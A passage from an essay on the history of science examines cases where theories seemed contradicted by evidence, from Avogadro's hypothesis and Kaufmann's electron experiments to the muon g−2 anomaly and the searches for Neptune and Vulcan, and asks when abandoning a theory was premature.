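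Cannizzaro was misled by calomel, the chloride with less chlorine. Norton notes that its vapour is now known to be a mixture of mercury and the other chloride. Their average weight is (200 + 271)/2 = 235.5, exactly what Cannizzaro expected from his incorrect formula, HgCl. The mistake did not make his atomic weight for mercury wrong, because the other chloride, the iodides and the specific heats all supported that weight. Gaudin's proposal had lacked such cross-checks in 1833.

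About 140 chemists met at Karlsruhe in September 1860 to settle their differences over atoms, molecules and formulas. Cannizzaro argued for his system there, but the meeting did not adopt it. At the close, his friend Angelo Pavesi handed out copies of Cannizzaro's outline. Lothar Meyer, later one of the founders of the periodic table, read it repeatedly at home and said that the scales seemed to fall from his eyes.

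### Vapours that were too light

The vapour densities of some compounds still contradicted the hypothesis. Ammonium chloride, NH₄Cl, has a molecular weight of 53.5, so its vapour should be 26.75 times as dense as hydrogen. The measured density was about half that. The defenders of Avogadro's hypothesis replied that heat splits each molecule into one of ammonia and one of hydrogen chloride, which doubles the volume without changing the weight. No one had noticed the splitting because the two gases recombine on cooling. The French chemist Henri Sainte-Claire Deville called such reversible splitting dissociation.

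This explanation had a testable consequence, which kept it from being an ad hoc change. Ammonia is lighter than hydrogen chloride and passes faster through a small opening. The textbook chapter *Dissociation* explains that chemists used this difference to separate the two gases, and so proved that both were present in the vapour. The chapter describes phosphorus pentachloride and sulphuric acid as splitting in a similar way.

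As late as 1877, Marignac wrote in *Chemical Equivalents and Atomic Weights* that chemists had demonstrated decomposition in only some of the anomalous vapours, and he still regarded Avogadro's principle as a hypothesis. Deville, who had named dissociation, rejected the principle altogether. But Marignac saw important support for it in August Kundt and Emil Warburg's recent finding that the specific heat of mercury vapour agreed with what the mechanical theory of heat predicts for a gas of single atoms. Their result did not depend on chemical formulas, and it supported the claim about mercury that Gaudin had made more than forty years earlier.

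### What delayed Avogadro's hypothesis

Anomalous densities cannot explain the whole delay, since most chemists had ignored the hypothesis for fifteen years before Dumas made his measurements. Berzelius held that atoms combine because they carry opposite electric charges, which left no reason for two atoms of oxygen to stay together. Dalton thought that the particles of any one gas repel each other. Merz (1906) adds that Avogadro had no new experiments to offer, and that his distinction between atoms and molecules seemed a needless complication. Salvi also lists Avogadro's isolation from other chemists and the small number of gases then known as reasons for the delay.

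The case is mixed on the first of the three tests for premature abandonment. Dumas gave up the hypothesis as a route to atomic weights, and mineral chemists largely dropped it, but Gerhardt and Laurent were using related ideas within a decade. On the second test, the contrary densities were Dumas's main reason for abandoning the hypothesis, but only one of several reasons for everyone else.

The third test gives a clearer answer than it did for Prout's hypothesis. Gaudin had the right interpretation in 1833, and the apparatus was already in use. A chemist who persisted could have measured the vapours of more compounds and compared them as Cannizzaro did. This would probably have saved years, though not the full quarter of a century. Norton reports the philosopher Alan Chalmers's argument that historians overrate Cannizzaro and neglect his debt to the organic chemists, whose results were not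 available in the 1830s. The scientific loss was also smaller than the confusion over formulas suggests. Berzelius's table of 1826 already had nearly correct weights for most common elements, apart from silver, silicon and the alkali metals. Chemists mainly went without a common system for judging which of their weights to trust.

### Schrödinger's first equation

In 1925 Schrödinger was looking for an equation to describe the electron as a wave, following a proposal by Louis de Broglie. He began with one that respected special relativity and applied it to hydrogen. Its energy levels are approximately

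E = −(R/n²) [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)].

Here n is a whole number that labels the main levels, R is the energy needed to remove the electron from the lowest one, and α is a constant of about 1/137. The term with α² splits each main level into several closely spaced levels, which produces the fine structure of the spectrum. Arnold Sommerfeld had obtained a formula of this form in 1916 with k equal to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, and it fitted the measurements. Schrödinger's equation gave k the values 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on instead.

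At n = 2, the splitting is proportional to the difference between the two values of 1/k. This difference is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in Sommerfeld's formula and 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 in Schrödinger's, so the new equation made the gap too wide by a factor of 8/3. Without relativity, the α² term disappears and the main levels remain, in agreement with Bohr's atom. Schrödinger published the simpler equation without relativity, which now bears his name.

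The fault was in the background assumption that the electron has no spin. Spin is the electron's own angular momentum, and it affects the electron's energy as it moves through the electric field of the nucleus. Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 included spin, and the values of k became whole numbers again.

Dirac told the story in *Scientific American* in 1963, as he had heard it from Schrödinger. In his version, the disagreement with experiment arose because no one yet knew about spin, and Schrödinger was disappointed and abandoned the work for some months before noticing that the cruder equation fitted. Dirac concluded that beauty in one's equations matters more than agreement with experiment, since a discrepancy may come from a minor feature that later work will clear up.

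The surviving papers fit this story only in part. The relativistic equation appears in three undated pages of notes on the hydrogen atom, which historians place around the end of 1925. *Annalen der Physik* received the paper with the simpler equation on 27 January 1926, so the interruption probably lasted weeks. Schrödinger also disclosed the failure in that paper, remarking that the relativistic treatment led to half-integer values. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit had already proposed spin in print in November 1925, although physicists were still disputing it and no one knew how to put it into a wave equation.

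By the three tests, Schrödinger hardly abandoned the equation prematurely. He set it aside because of the contrary result, but he sent it for publication in June 1926, after Oskar Klein had independently done the same. Had he trusted it more, he could have been the first to publish what physicists now call the Klein–Gordon equation. He still would not have obtained the right fine structure, because the equation is wrong for electrons. Dirac himself rejected it for the electron in 1928, partly because it did not give sensible probabilities for finding the particle at a given place. In 1934 Wolfgang Pauli and Victor Weisskopf showed that it could describe particles without spin.

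## When the measurement or the calculation was wrong

Dumas's vapour densities and the hydrogen spectrum that stopped Schrödinger were both correct. Other theories have seemed to conflict with experiment because an experimenter misjudged what was happening inside the apparatus or a theorist miscalculated what the theory predicted. Until someone repeats the experiment or the calculation, physicists have to decide how seriously to take the conflict.

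### Kaufmann's electrons

Around 1900 physicists had reason to think that an electron becomes harder to deflect as it speeds up. A moving charge carries a magnetic field with it, and changing the charge's motion means changing the field too, which takes extra force. The German theorist Max Abraham argued that all the electron's mass came from effects of this kind, and he calculated how the mass should grow with speed if the electron were a rigid sphere. Lorentz obtained a different formula in 1904 by applying his contraction hypothesis to the electron. In 1905 Einstein derived Lorentz's formula without assuming anything about the electron's shape, using only the constancy of the speed of light and the principle of relativity, according to which the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion. Alfred Bucherer, a physicist at Bonn, had proposed a third formula, for an electron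 that changes shape but not volume.

Let m₀ be the mass of an electron at rest and β its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. For the mass that resists a sideways push, Weinstein (2012), in *Variation of Mass with Velocity*, gives these formulas:

- Abraham: m = (3m₀/4β²) × [((1 + β²)/2β) × ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) − 1]
- Lorentz and Einstein: m = m₀/(1 − β²)^(1/2)
- Bucherer: m = m₀/(1 − β²)^(1/3)

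The table shows what they imply for m/m₀.

| Speed (β) | Bucherer | Abraham | Lorentz and Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.74 | 1.82 | 2.29 |

Electrons in the discharge tubes of the time reached only about 0.3 times the speed of light, where the formulas differ by a per cent or two. Radium emits much faster electrons, called beta rays. Walter Kaufmann, a German experimenter, put a little radium salt in an evacuated vessel and passed its beta rays through parallel electric and magnetic fields. The electric field pushed the electrons to one side, and the magnetic field pushed them at right angles to that. Faster electrons were deflected less, so rays of many speeds traced a curve on a photographic plate, and each point on the curve gave a speed and a mass.

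In 1902 Kaufmann reported that Abraham's formula fitted his data exactly. Lorentz then showed that his own formula agreed with Kaufmann's data too, so Kaufmann repeated the measurements more precisely. In 1905 he concluded that the new results contradicted the theories of Lorentz and Einstein. If so, he added, the attempt to base physics on the principle of relativity had also failed.

In March 1906 Lorentz wrote to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré that the new results contradicted his hypothesis, that he had to abandon it, and that he was at a loss. In lectures at Columbia University that spring, he still thought the idea worth a closer look, although physicists would very likely have to drop it.

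Planck recalculated the fields in Kaufmann's apparatus and compared nine of the measured points with the theories of Abraham and Lorentz. He found no serious mistake, but neither theory fitted well. When he presented this at a meeting in Stuttgart in September 1906, Kaufmann agreed that neither fitted but insisted that the deviations from Lorentz's theory were much larger, and too large to explain unless the experiment contained some mistake of principle. Planck rightly replied that a smaller deviation did not show which theory was preferable. If either theory was true, it failed to fit because some auxiliary assumption was wrong, and the same error could be distorting the comparison with the other theory.

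The fault was harder to find. One possibility was that ions produced by the beta rays had made the electric field between the metal plates uneven. Kaufmann calculated the effect and found the field extremely close to uniform, as Planck told Einstein in November 1907.

Einstein published his view the next month. He conceded that the deviations were systematic and that Abraham's and Bucherer's curves lay significantly closer to the data than his. He wanted more varied observations before deciding whether the cause was an unrecognized source of error or a fault in relativity. He also thought the rival theories improbable, because their assumptions about the moving electron did not follow from any theory covering a wider range of phenomena. This gave him a reason to doubt Kaufmann's result without knowing what was wrong with it. But Abraham could have defended his theory in much the same way,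 since he hoped to derive all of mechanics from electromagnetism.

### Bucherer's test and its weaknesses

Bucherer used a different design. He set the electric and magnetic fields at right angles, so that their forces on an electron opposed each other, and put the radium between two silvered glass plates a quarter of a millimetre apart. Only electrons on which the forces balanced could escape through so narrow a gap. For a ray at angle α to the magnetic field, the forces balance when

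v = E/(B sin α),

where E and B are the strengths of the electric and magnetic fields. With about 500 volts across the plates and a field of 140 gauss, E/B is roughly 0.48 times the speed of light. Each direction therefore selected a single speed, from 0.48 upwards. Beyond the plates the magnetic field alone bent the rays, and the amount of bending gave the mass.

In 1908 Bucherer found that his data fitted the Lorentz–Einstein formula but not Abraham's. He wrote to Einstein, "I have thereby definitively disproved my own principle." Kaufmann had thought Bucherer's own formula compatible with the earlier data, so Bucherer had no personal reason to want this result.

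Bucherer's experiment persuaded many physicists, but it was weaker than he thought. Adolf Bestelmeyer, who had used a similar method on slower electrons, objected that rays on which the forces did not balance might still have reached the photographic plate. Günther Neumann improved the apparatus to meet this criticism and in 1914 again found agreement with Lorentz and Einstein. Lorentz wrote the following year that the later experiments had in all probability removed the only objection to the principle of relativity. Then in 1938 C. T. Zahn and A. H. Spees argued that Bucherer's and Neumann's experiments also rested on mistaken assumptions about the apparatus. The experiments could show that mass increases with speed, but could not decide between the formulas. No experiment of this type was precise enough to do so until 1940.

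By then physicists had long had other evidence. In 1917 Karl Glitscher showed that the fine structure of the hydrogen spectrum agreed with the relativistic formula and not with Abraham's. A strict falsificationist would have rejected relativity in 1906 and Abraham's theory in 1908, both for poor reasons.

Waiting did little harm in this case. Bucherer needed one new apparatus and about two years. Theorists could keep working in the meantime, and in 1906, with Kaufmann's result still unanswered, Planck worked out the relativistic form of Newton's second law.

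### A theory published against four experiments

Half a century later, two physicists proposed a theory of the weak force while admitting that several experiments contradicted it. The weak force causes beta decay, in which a neutron in a nucleus turns into a proton and emits an electron and a very light neutral particle, a neutrino (strictly, an antineutrino). Enrico Fermi gave the first theory of beta decay in 1934. Relativity allows the interaction five basic mathematical forms, called scalar (S), pseudoscalar (P), vector (V), axial vector (A) and tensor (T). Fermi chose V by analogy with electromagnetism.

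The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Experiment in Physics* describes how experimenters narrowed the choice. Some decays change the spin of the nucleus in a way that requires A or T. Others, between two nuclei without spin, require S or V. Mixing S with V, or A with T, would distort the distribution of electron energies, and nobody observed this. By the early 1950s these and similar arguments had left two candidates, VA and STP.

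Helium-6 offered a clean test, since only A and T can contribute to its decay. If θ is the angle between the electron and the neutrino, the number of decays at that angle is proportional to

1 + a(v/c) cos θ,

where v is the electron's speed and c the speed of light. T requires a = +1/3, and A requires a = −1/3. No one could detect the neutrino directly, so B. M. Rustad and S. L. Ruby detected the electron and the recoiling nucleus together, and compared the angles between them with what each form predicted. Their experiments of 1953 and 1955 gave a = 0.33 ± 0.08. This was just what T required, and it lay eight times the stated error away from the value for A. Several review articles accepted it.

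A calculation had supported the same conclusion. In 1952 Albert Petschek and Robert Marshak found that only a mixture of T and P would fit the electron spectrum of one radioactive nucleus, then called radium E. They warned that an error of 0.1 per cent in one correction could change a key term by up to 25 per cent. Their argument failed when a measurement of the nucleus's spin gave a value that their analysis had ruled out.

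Early in 1957 experimenters discovered that the weak force distinguishes left from right. New results on the decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, pointed to V and A. Physicists had hoped since the late 1940s that one interaction governed all weak processes, because their strengths were so similar, but beta decay now seemed to have a different form from muon decay. The beta-decay results were also inconsistent with one another, since an experiment on argon-35 favoured V over S. At a conference in Rochester, New York, that April, the theorist T. D. Lee asked for even the old experiments to be rechecked.

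Marshak and his graduate student E. C. G. Sudarshan concluded that a combination of V and A, which physicists later called V−A, was the only one that could serve for every weak process. In the paper they presented in Italy that September, they listed four experiments that contradicted it:

- the angles in helium-6 decay;
- the direction of the electron's spin in muon decay;
- the frequency with which the pion, another short-lived particle, decays into an electron;
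- the asymmetry in the decay of neutrons with aligned spins.

In *Origin of the Universal V-A theory*, Sudarshan and Marshak (1994) quote their own earlier statement that all four experiments "should be redone", and that if any of the results held up, physicists would have to give up either the universal V and A interaction or one of two assumptions about neutrinos and related particles. Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann published the same interaction in *Theory of the Fermi Interaction* (1958), and the muon lifetime they calculated from it matched the measured value to within the experimental error of 2 per cent. Gell-Mann recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he too had explained in print which experiments would have to be wrong.

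Sudarshan and Marshak were in a stronger position than Einstein had been in 1907. Some of the results against their theory conflicted with other recent experiments, so there was evidence of a mistake apart from any preference for the theory. They also said in advance what would make them abandon it. Other theorists had deferred to the data. In 1955 Berthold Stech and Hans Jensen used a symmetry argument to narrow the options to V−A and a combination of S, P and T, and they preferred the combination because of the experiments.

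In 1958 C. S. Wu and A. Schwarzschild found the fault in the helium-6 experiment. Finding the angle between an electron and a nucleus requires knowing where the decay took place. Rustad and Ruby had assumed that the helium decayed inside a small space between an aluminium hemisphere and the opening to the pump. Wu and Schwarzschild used calculations and a physical model of the gas system and found that about 12 per cent of the gas lay outside this space, which changed the result considerably.

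A new experiment with a better gas target gave a = −0.39 ± 0.02. This value differed from −1/3 by almost three times its stated error, but its negative sign was enough to exclude T. Later values, which Erozolimskii tabulated in *Check of V-A Variant in β Decay of Nuclei*, lie close to −1/3.

Within a year and a half of the Italian conference, experimenters had redone all four experiments, and all four results now agreed with V−A. Maurice Goldhaber and colleagues also measured the direction of the neutrino's spin in a decay of europium-152 and found that the neutrino was left-handed, as the theory required. Small teams could repeat these laboratory experiments in months. The mistake had done more harm while no one suspected it, since specialists had treated T as established for about four years.

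### Clairaut and the missing half of the Moon's motion

The Moon's apogee, the point of its orbit farthest from the Earth, travels around the Earth in about nine years because the Sun's pull disturbs the orbit. Newton could account for only half of this motion. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut used the newer methods of calculus but kept getting a period of 18 years, according to Bodenmann (2010) in *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*. IMCCE's *Une breve histoire de la mecanique celeste I* (2022) gives the calculated advance as 1°31′28″ for each revolution of the Moon, whereas the true figure is about 3°. Leonhard Euler in Berlin and Jean le Rond d'Alembert in Paris found the same discrepancy.

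On 15 November 1747 Clairaut told the Paris Academy of Sciences that Newton's inverse-square law was only approximately true. He proposed an extra term that weakened faster with distance than the inverse square, so that it would matter between the Earth and the Moon but almost vanish between the Earth and the Sun. Euler agreed that the law seemed to fail, but objected that the new term would be too large for Mercury, which orbits close to the Sun. D'Alembert suggested an additional magnetic force from the Moon. The naturalist Buffon defended Newton's law on metaphysical grounds but did not contribute to the mathematics.

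The evidence against Newton's law looked excellent, because astronomers had observed the motion of the Moon's apogee for centuries and three of the best mathematicians in Europe agreed on what the law predicted. But all three had relied on similar approximations. The motion of three bodies under gravity has no simple exact solution, so mathematicians calculate a first approximation and then add corrections, which they expect to be small.

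Later astronomers expressed the apogee's advance as a series, which makes the trouble easy to see. Let m be the length of the month divided by the length of the year, about 0.075. As a fraction of a full circle, the advance during each revolution of the Moon is approximately

(3/4)m² + (225/32)m³ + (4071/128)m⁴ + …

The first term comes to 1.51°, almost exactly the figure that had troubled Clairaut. The second term has an extra factor of m, which is less than a tenth, but its coefficient is more than nine times as large, so it adds another 1.06°. The third adds 0.36° and the fourth 0.11°, which brings the total to 3.04° and removes the discrepancy.

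Clairaut realized independently that the terms he had neglected were important. According to the nineteenth-century historian Whewell, he discovered this while tracing the consequences of his modified law. He deposited sealed accounts in London and Paris so that nobody could claim to have corrected him, and on 17 May 1749 he told the academy that Newton's law was sufficient after all.

Euler was not convinced until he could see the calculation, which Clairaut kept from him. He persuaded the St Petersburg Academy to offer a prize for an answer to the question. As a judge, he received Clairaut's entry in February 1751 and spent March checking it.

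Clairaut could have found his error in 1747, since he needed only more algebra, not a new observation or instrument. Yet his mistaken proposal seems to have done little harm and some good. Unlike Buffon, who defended Newton's law, Clairaut concluded that it was false, but he kept calculating. If Whewell is right, working seriously on the alternative led Clairaut back to Newton's law.

### The muon's magnetism

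Physicists can now carry such series much further than Clairaut could, but they cannot obtain one part of the prediction for the muon's magnetism this way. The muon acts as a tiny magnet, whose strength is expressed by a number g. Dirac's equation sets g at exactly 2. Short-lived particles that continually appear and vanish around the muon make g slightly larger, and physicists express the excess as a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00117. Undiscovered particles would also contribute to a, so comparing its measured and predicted values tests the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles.

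Experimenters measure a by sending muons round a ring in a uniform magnetic field. The direction of a muon's spin turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and the difference between the two rates is proportional to a. The rates would be equal if g were exactly 2. When the muons decay, they emit positrons, the positive counterparts of electrons. The most energetic positrons tend to go in the direction of the spin, so detectors can follow its rotation.

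An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which published its final report in 2006, found a higher value for the muon's anomalous magnetic moment than theorists predicted. In April 2021 Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, announced the first result from a new experiment, which agreed with Brookhaven's. In units of 10⁻¹¹, the combined measurement was 116,592,061 ± 41, while an international group of theorists had predicted 116,591,810 ± 43 in 2020. The gap of 251 ± 59, or 4.2 standard errors, was strong evidence of a discrepancy but fell short of the five standard errors that particle physicists usually require before they claim a discovery.

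Fermilab collected data from 2018 to 2023 and announced its final value in June 2025. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 116,592,070.5 ± 14.8. To avoid steering the result, the analysts used a clock whose exact setting outsiders kept secret until the team had finalized its corrections.

The larger dataset and further checks revealed mistakes in the earlier results, including one wrong sign. Correcting them moved the first result by 50 parts per billion and the second by 98. These errors were too small to explain the 2021 gap of more than 2,000 parts per billion.

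The prediction, by contrast, changed a great deal. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025) lists the prediction's parts, again in units of 10⁻¹¹.

| Contribution | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | 116,584,718.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak force | 154.4 | 0.4 |
| Hadronic vacuum polarization | 7,045 | 61 |
| Hadronic light-by-light scattering | 115.5 | 9.9 |
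| Total | 116,592,033 | 62 |

Almost all the uncertainty comes from hadronic vacuum polarization, in which a photon briefly turns into quarks and back. At the energies that matter, the force between quarks is too strong to calculate the effect as a series of shrinking corrections. In 2020 the theorists instead used measurements of the rate at which colliding electrons and positrons produce hadrons, the particles made of quarks. A formula connects this rate to the contribution from hadronic vacuum polarization, and it gave 6,931 ± 40 for the main part.

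The other method, lattice calculation, solves the equations of the strong force numerically on a grid of points in space and time. The BMW collaboration published the first lattice result with an error below one per cent in 2021, and it was higher than the value from collisions. By 2025 theorists could combine results from 17 papers by eight lattice groups, and the combined value was 7,132 ± 61.

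Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues adopted the lattice value in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025). The measured and predicted values of a now differ by only 38 ± 63 units. Since 2021 the prediction has risen by 223 units and the measurement by about 10.

Theorists had a reason for the switch besides the better agreement it produced. Two of the collision experiments behind the 2020 figure, BABAR and KLOE, already disagreed, and the theorists had widened their uncertainty to allow for this. Then CMD-3, an experiment in Novosibirsk, Russia, reported a higher rate than the earlier experiments and differed from KLOE by more than five standard errors. Hertzog and Hoferichter argue that no average of such results would be meaningful.

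In 2021, physicists could already have known that the hadronic contribution was the weak point of the prediction, because the collision data conflicted and one precise lattice result disagreed with the official value. This was a good reason not to declare the Standard Model refuted. Checking the measurement was still worthwhile, because no one could exclude a mistake at Brookhaven until Fermilab repeated it. Repeating the measurement took a collaboration of 36 institutions, six years of running and more than 300 billion positrons.

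Unlike in Clairaut's case, nobody has yet found the error. Aguillard and colleagues (2026) describe their result as fully compatible with the Standard Model, but add that physicists must resolve the conflict between the lattice and collision values before the comparison is firm. *Precision Muon Physics*, a review from November 2026, still relies on the 2025 prediction, whose uncertainty is about four times that of the measurement. Newer collision results have not resolved this conflict. Preliminary figures from a new BABAR analysis almost match its old ones, while those from SND, another Novosibirsk experiment, have moved closer to CMD-3.

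If the 2020 prediction is right after all, there would again be a gap of about 260 ± 45, nearly six standard errors. Physicists are designing an experiment at CERN, MUonE, to determine the disputed contribution in a third way, by scattering muons off electrons.

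## When an unseen body or particle was suspected

A prediction can fail even when the measurement, the calculation and the law are all correct, because something unseen is affecting the outcome. Lakatos's story of an imaginary physicist who kept proposing unseen causes exaggerated a strategy that scientists really use. In 1846 it led astronomers to Neptune. Thirteen years later one of those astronomers used it to try to explain Mercury's orbit, but this time the law of gravity was at fault. In 1930 a physicist used it to save the conservation of energy by proposing a particle that no one detected for 26 years.

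### Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but astronomers had recorded it as a star 17 times since 1690. Alexis Bouvard could not fit one orbit to the old and new positions, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. He blamed the old observations, but Uranus soon strayed from the positions in his tables. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes a discrepancy that almost disappeared around 1830 but was larger than ever by the 1840s. It was between 50 and 100 arcseconds. An arcsecond (″) is 1/3600 of a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,800″ across.

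Astronomers considered several causes for the changes in Uranus's orbit. A comet might have struck the planet around 1781, but a single blow could not explain why the orbit kept changing. Neither a resisting medium nor a heavy moon fit the planet's observed positions. Another possibility was that gravity behaved differently so far from the Sun. In the 1820s Friedrich Bessel suggested that its strength might vary from one body to another, but experiments had ruled this out by the 1840s (Lahav and Massimi, 2014, *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*). The remaining candidate was an unknown planet.

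Urbain Le Verrier took up the problem in Paris in 1845. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, shows that he first recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn, corrected the old observations again, and compared the results with 262 modern observations. The discrepancy shrank but was still larger than the errors of observation. He would consider changing the law of gravity only as a last resort, because astronomers, including Clairaut, had doubted it before and closer study had always confirmed it.

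Astronomers also had reason to doubt the list of planets rather than the law of gravity. As Bamford argues in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, they knew so little about the region beyond Uranus that its emptiness was merely a convenient assumption. The law of gravity had a century and a half of successes behind it.

Le Verrier had to work backwards from the deviations to the planet. A heavy, distant planet and a lighter, nearer one would disturb Uranus in much the same way, so he needed a starting guess for the distance. He took it from the Titius–Bode rule, an unexplained pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun:

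a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

where the Earth's distance is 1. For Uranus n is 6, which gives 19.6, close to the true 19.2. The next planet should then be at 38.8. Le Verrier adjusted the planet's orbit and mass, along with the orbit of Uranus, until the discrepancies fell to a few arcseconds.

Le Verrier's letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, until they found one that was not on the chart. It lay 52 arcminutes from the predicted place, less than twice the width of the Moon, and by the next night it had moved, as a planet would.

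John Couch Adams in Cambridge had independently made a similar calculation, but he published nothing before Neptune's discovery, and his predicted positions for the planet varied by about 20 degrees. An astronomer searching at Cambridge had recorded Neptune in August without recognizing it.

The predicted position was good, but the predicted orbits, which Krajnović tabulates, were not.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
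|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36.2 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Eccentricity (0 = circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Sun = 1) | 0.00011 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |

Le Verrier had stated that the planet's mean distance could not be less than 35.04 astronomical units. Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, concluded that Neptune was not the planet of the calculations and that Galle had found it by "a happy accident". Le Verrier replied that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only between 1812 and 1842. To explain those disturbances he had to get Neptune's direction right, but too large a mass could make up for too great a distance. His defence was fair, because both predicted orbits were elongated and came close to Neptune's real path in those decades. Le Verrier's orbit put the planet at 33 units at the time of the discovery,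 closer than its mean distance of 36.

Further evidence settled the matter. Astronomers calculated Neptune's mass from its moon Triton, discovered within weeks of the planet, and used a French observation from 1795 to help fix its orbit. With the correct values, Peirce himself found that Neptune accounted for the motion of Uranus, including the troublesome observation of 1690. In Serious Science's *Popper and Kuhn on Theory Change*, Worrall contrasts Neptune with the creationist claim that God made the rocks with fossils already in them. Both remove a contradiction, but only the planet gave anyone something new to look for, and Lakatos made this his criterion.

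### Mercury

Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun, mainly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier compared his calculations with 21 timings of Mercury's passage across the Sun's face, made between 1697 and 1848. The planets should have moved the perihelion by 526.7″ a century. When he added another 38″, all the discrepancies fell below one second, and most fell below half a second.

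Making Venus a tenth heavier would have explained Mercury's extra motion, but it would also have made the tilt of the Earth's axis change faster than astronomers observed. Le Verrier therefore proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit. He was surprised that no one had seen such a planet cross the Sun, so he suggested a swarm of smaller bodies as an alternative.

That December a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had watched a small body cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier arrived at his house unannounced, questioned him, inspected his instruments and believed him. The planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers had other reports too, and *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions a list of supposed transits from 1761 to 1865. At a solar eclipse in 1878, two experienced American observers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, also reported unknown objects near the Sun. None of these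 sightings led to a planet that anyone could find again.

Later work confirmed the anomaly. Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer, raised it to about 43″ in 1882. By 1895 he had an observed advance of 575.1″ and a calculated one of 531.7″, which left 43.4″ ± 2.1″ unexplained. Smith explains in *Closing the Loop* that Newcomb rejected many proposed causes because they would have disturbed the other inner planets too. He also rejected a flattened Sun as the cause, since measurements showed the Sun was too nearly round.

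Asaph Hall, another American astronomer, suggested in 1894 that gravity might weaken slightly faster than the inverse square. If the force varies as 1/r²⁺ᵟ, where δ is very small, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by about 180° × δ, or 648,000″ × δ, in each revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions a century, so

δ = 43 / (648,000 × 415) = 0.00000016.

*The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) attributes this figure to Hall. Newcomb used the correction in his planetary tables and thought it might have a physical basis. Unlike many repairs, it also changed the predictions for other orbits. The Moon makes 1,337 revolutions a century, so the same formula turns its orbit by about an extra 139″ a century. In 1903 Ernest Brown, who was working out a much more exact theory of the Moon, announced that the Moon's motion ruled out so large a change.

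Dust was harder to rule out. In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger attributed the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion to the particles that scatter sunlight in the zodiacal light, a faint glow visible after dusk and before dawn. The dust existed, but he could adjust its density and arrangement to fit the planets' observed motions.

In November 1915 Einstein calculated the advance from general relativity, his new theory of gravity. For each revolution it is

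6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's mean distance and e the eccentricity of its orbit. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035″, or 43″ a century. The formula contains no quantity that Einstein could adjust to fit Mercury. An earlier version of the theory had given him only 18″ in 1913, and he had carried on with it regardless.

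The table lists the unexplained advances that Newcomb found in 1895, in arcseconds per century, alongside the two laws that could account for Mercury's advance.

| Planet | Newcomb's anomaly | Hall's law | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.4 ± 2.1 | 43.4 | 43.0 |
| Venus | 10.6 ± 36.5 | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| Earth | 6.9 ± 7.8 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Mars | 9.0 ± 3.8 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

Hall's law fit the planets' motions as well as Einstein's theory did, and fit Mars rather better, though Newcomb's figure for Mars later proved much too high. The Moon's motion counted against Hall's law. Einstein's theory had the advantage of also predicting how much the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers tested at the eclipse of 1919.

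### Telling the two cases apart in 1880

In 1880, the pattern of the discrepancy gave astronomers one good clue to whether an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury, as Neptune had disturbed Uranus. Uranus had run ahead and fallen behind over several decades as Neptune drew near and receded, so the timing indicated a direction in the sky, and Le Verrier could tell Galle where to point a telescope. Mercury's perihelion had a steady extra advance. A small planet, a larger one closer to the Sun, or a ring of fragments could all produce that, and none of them had to be in a particular place on a given night, so Le Verrier could not tell observers where to look for Vulcan from Mercury's motion alone.

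The search results were another clue. Galle found Neptune on the first night, whereas observers reported sightings of Vulcan for two decades that no one could repeat. This counted against a single large planet, but much less against a swarm of small bodies, which would be nearly invisible in the Sun's glare. Replacing the planet with a swarm therefore made the proposal harder to refute but less informative, much as Marignac's and Dumas's changes to Prout's unit had done to his hypothesis.

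The discovery of Neptune was a precedent for suspecting an unseen body rather than a fault in Newton's theory, and Mercury was not the only anomaly. The Moon, Encke's comet and Halley's comet also strayed from their calculated paths. Smith quotes Steven Weinberg's remark that no single disagreement "stands up and waves a flag" to show that it is important. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones established that the Moon's remaining deviation came from irregularities in the Earth's rotation. One of Newcomb's smaller anomalies, in the orbit of Venus, disappeared when an astronomer recalculated it in the 1950s.

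So the evidence of 1880 justified doubting Vulcan, but not concluding that Newton's law was false. Even Hall's proposed modest change to the law could not be tested then. Observers knew the motion of the Moon's orbit to about 30″ a century, which was precise enough, but no one could yet calculate it that precisely.

Keeping Newton's law probably did little harm, since general relativity depended on ideas about space and time that did not exist before 1905. It also helped, because the 43″ is what remains after subtracting the Newtonian effects of the other planets. Einstein's first success therefore relied on decades of work by people who had assumed that Newton was right. Lahav and Massimi use the two planets to frame the present choice between dark matter and a change in the law of gravity.

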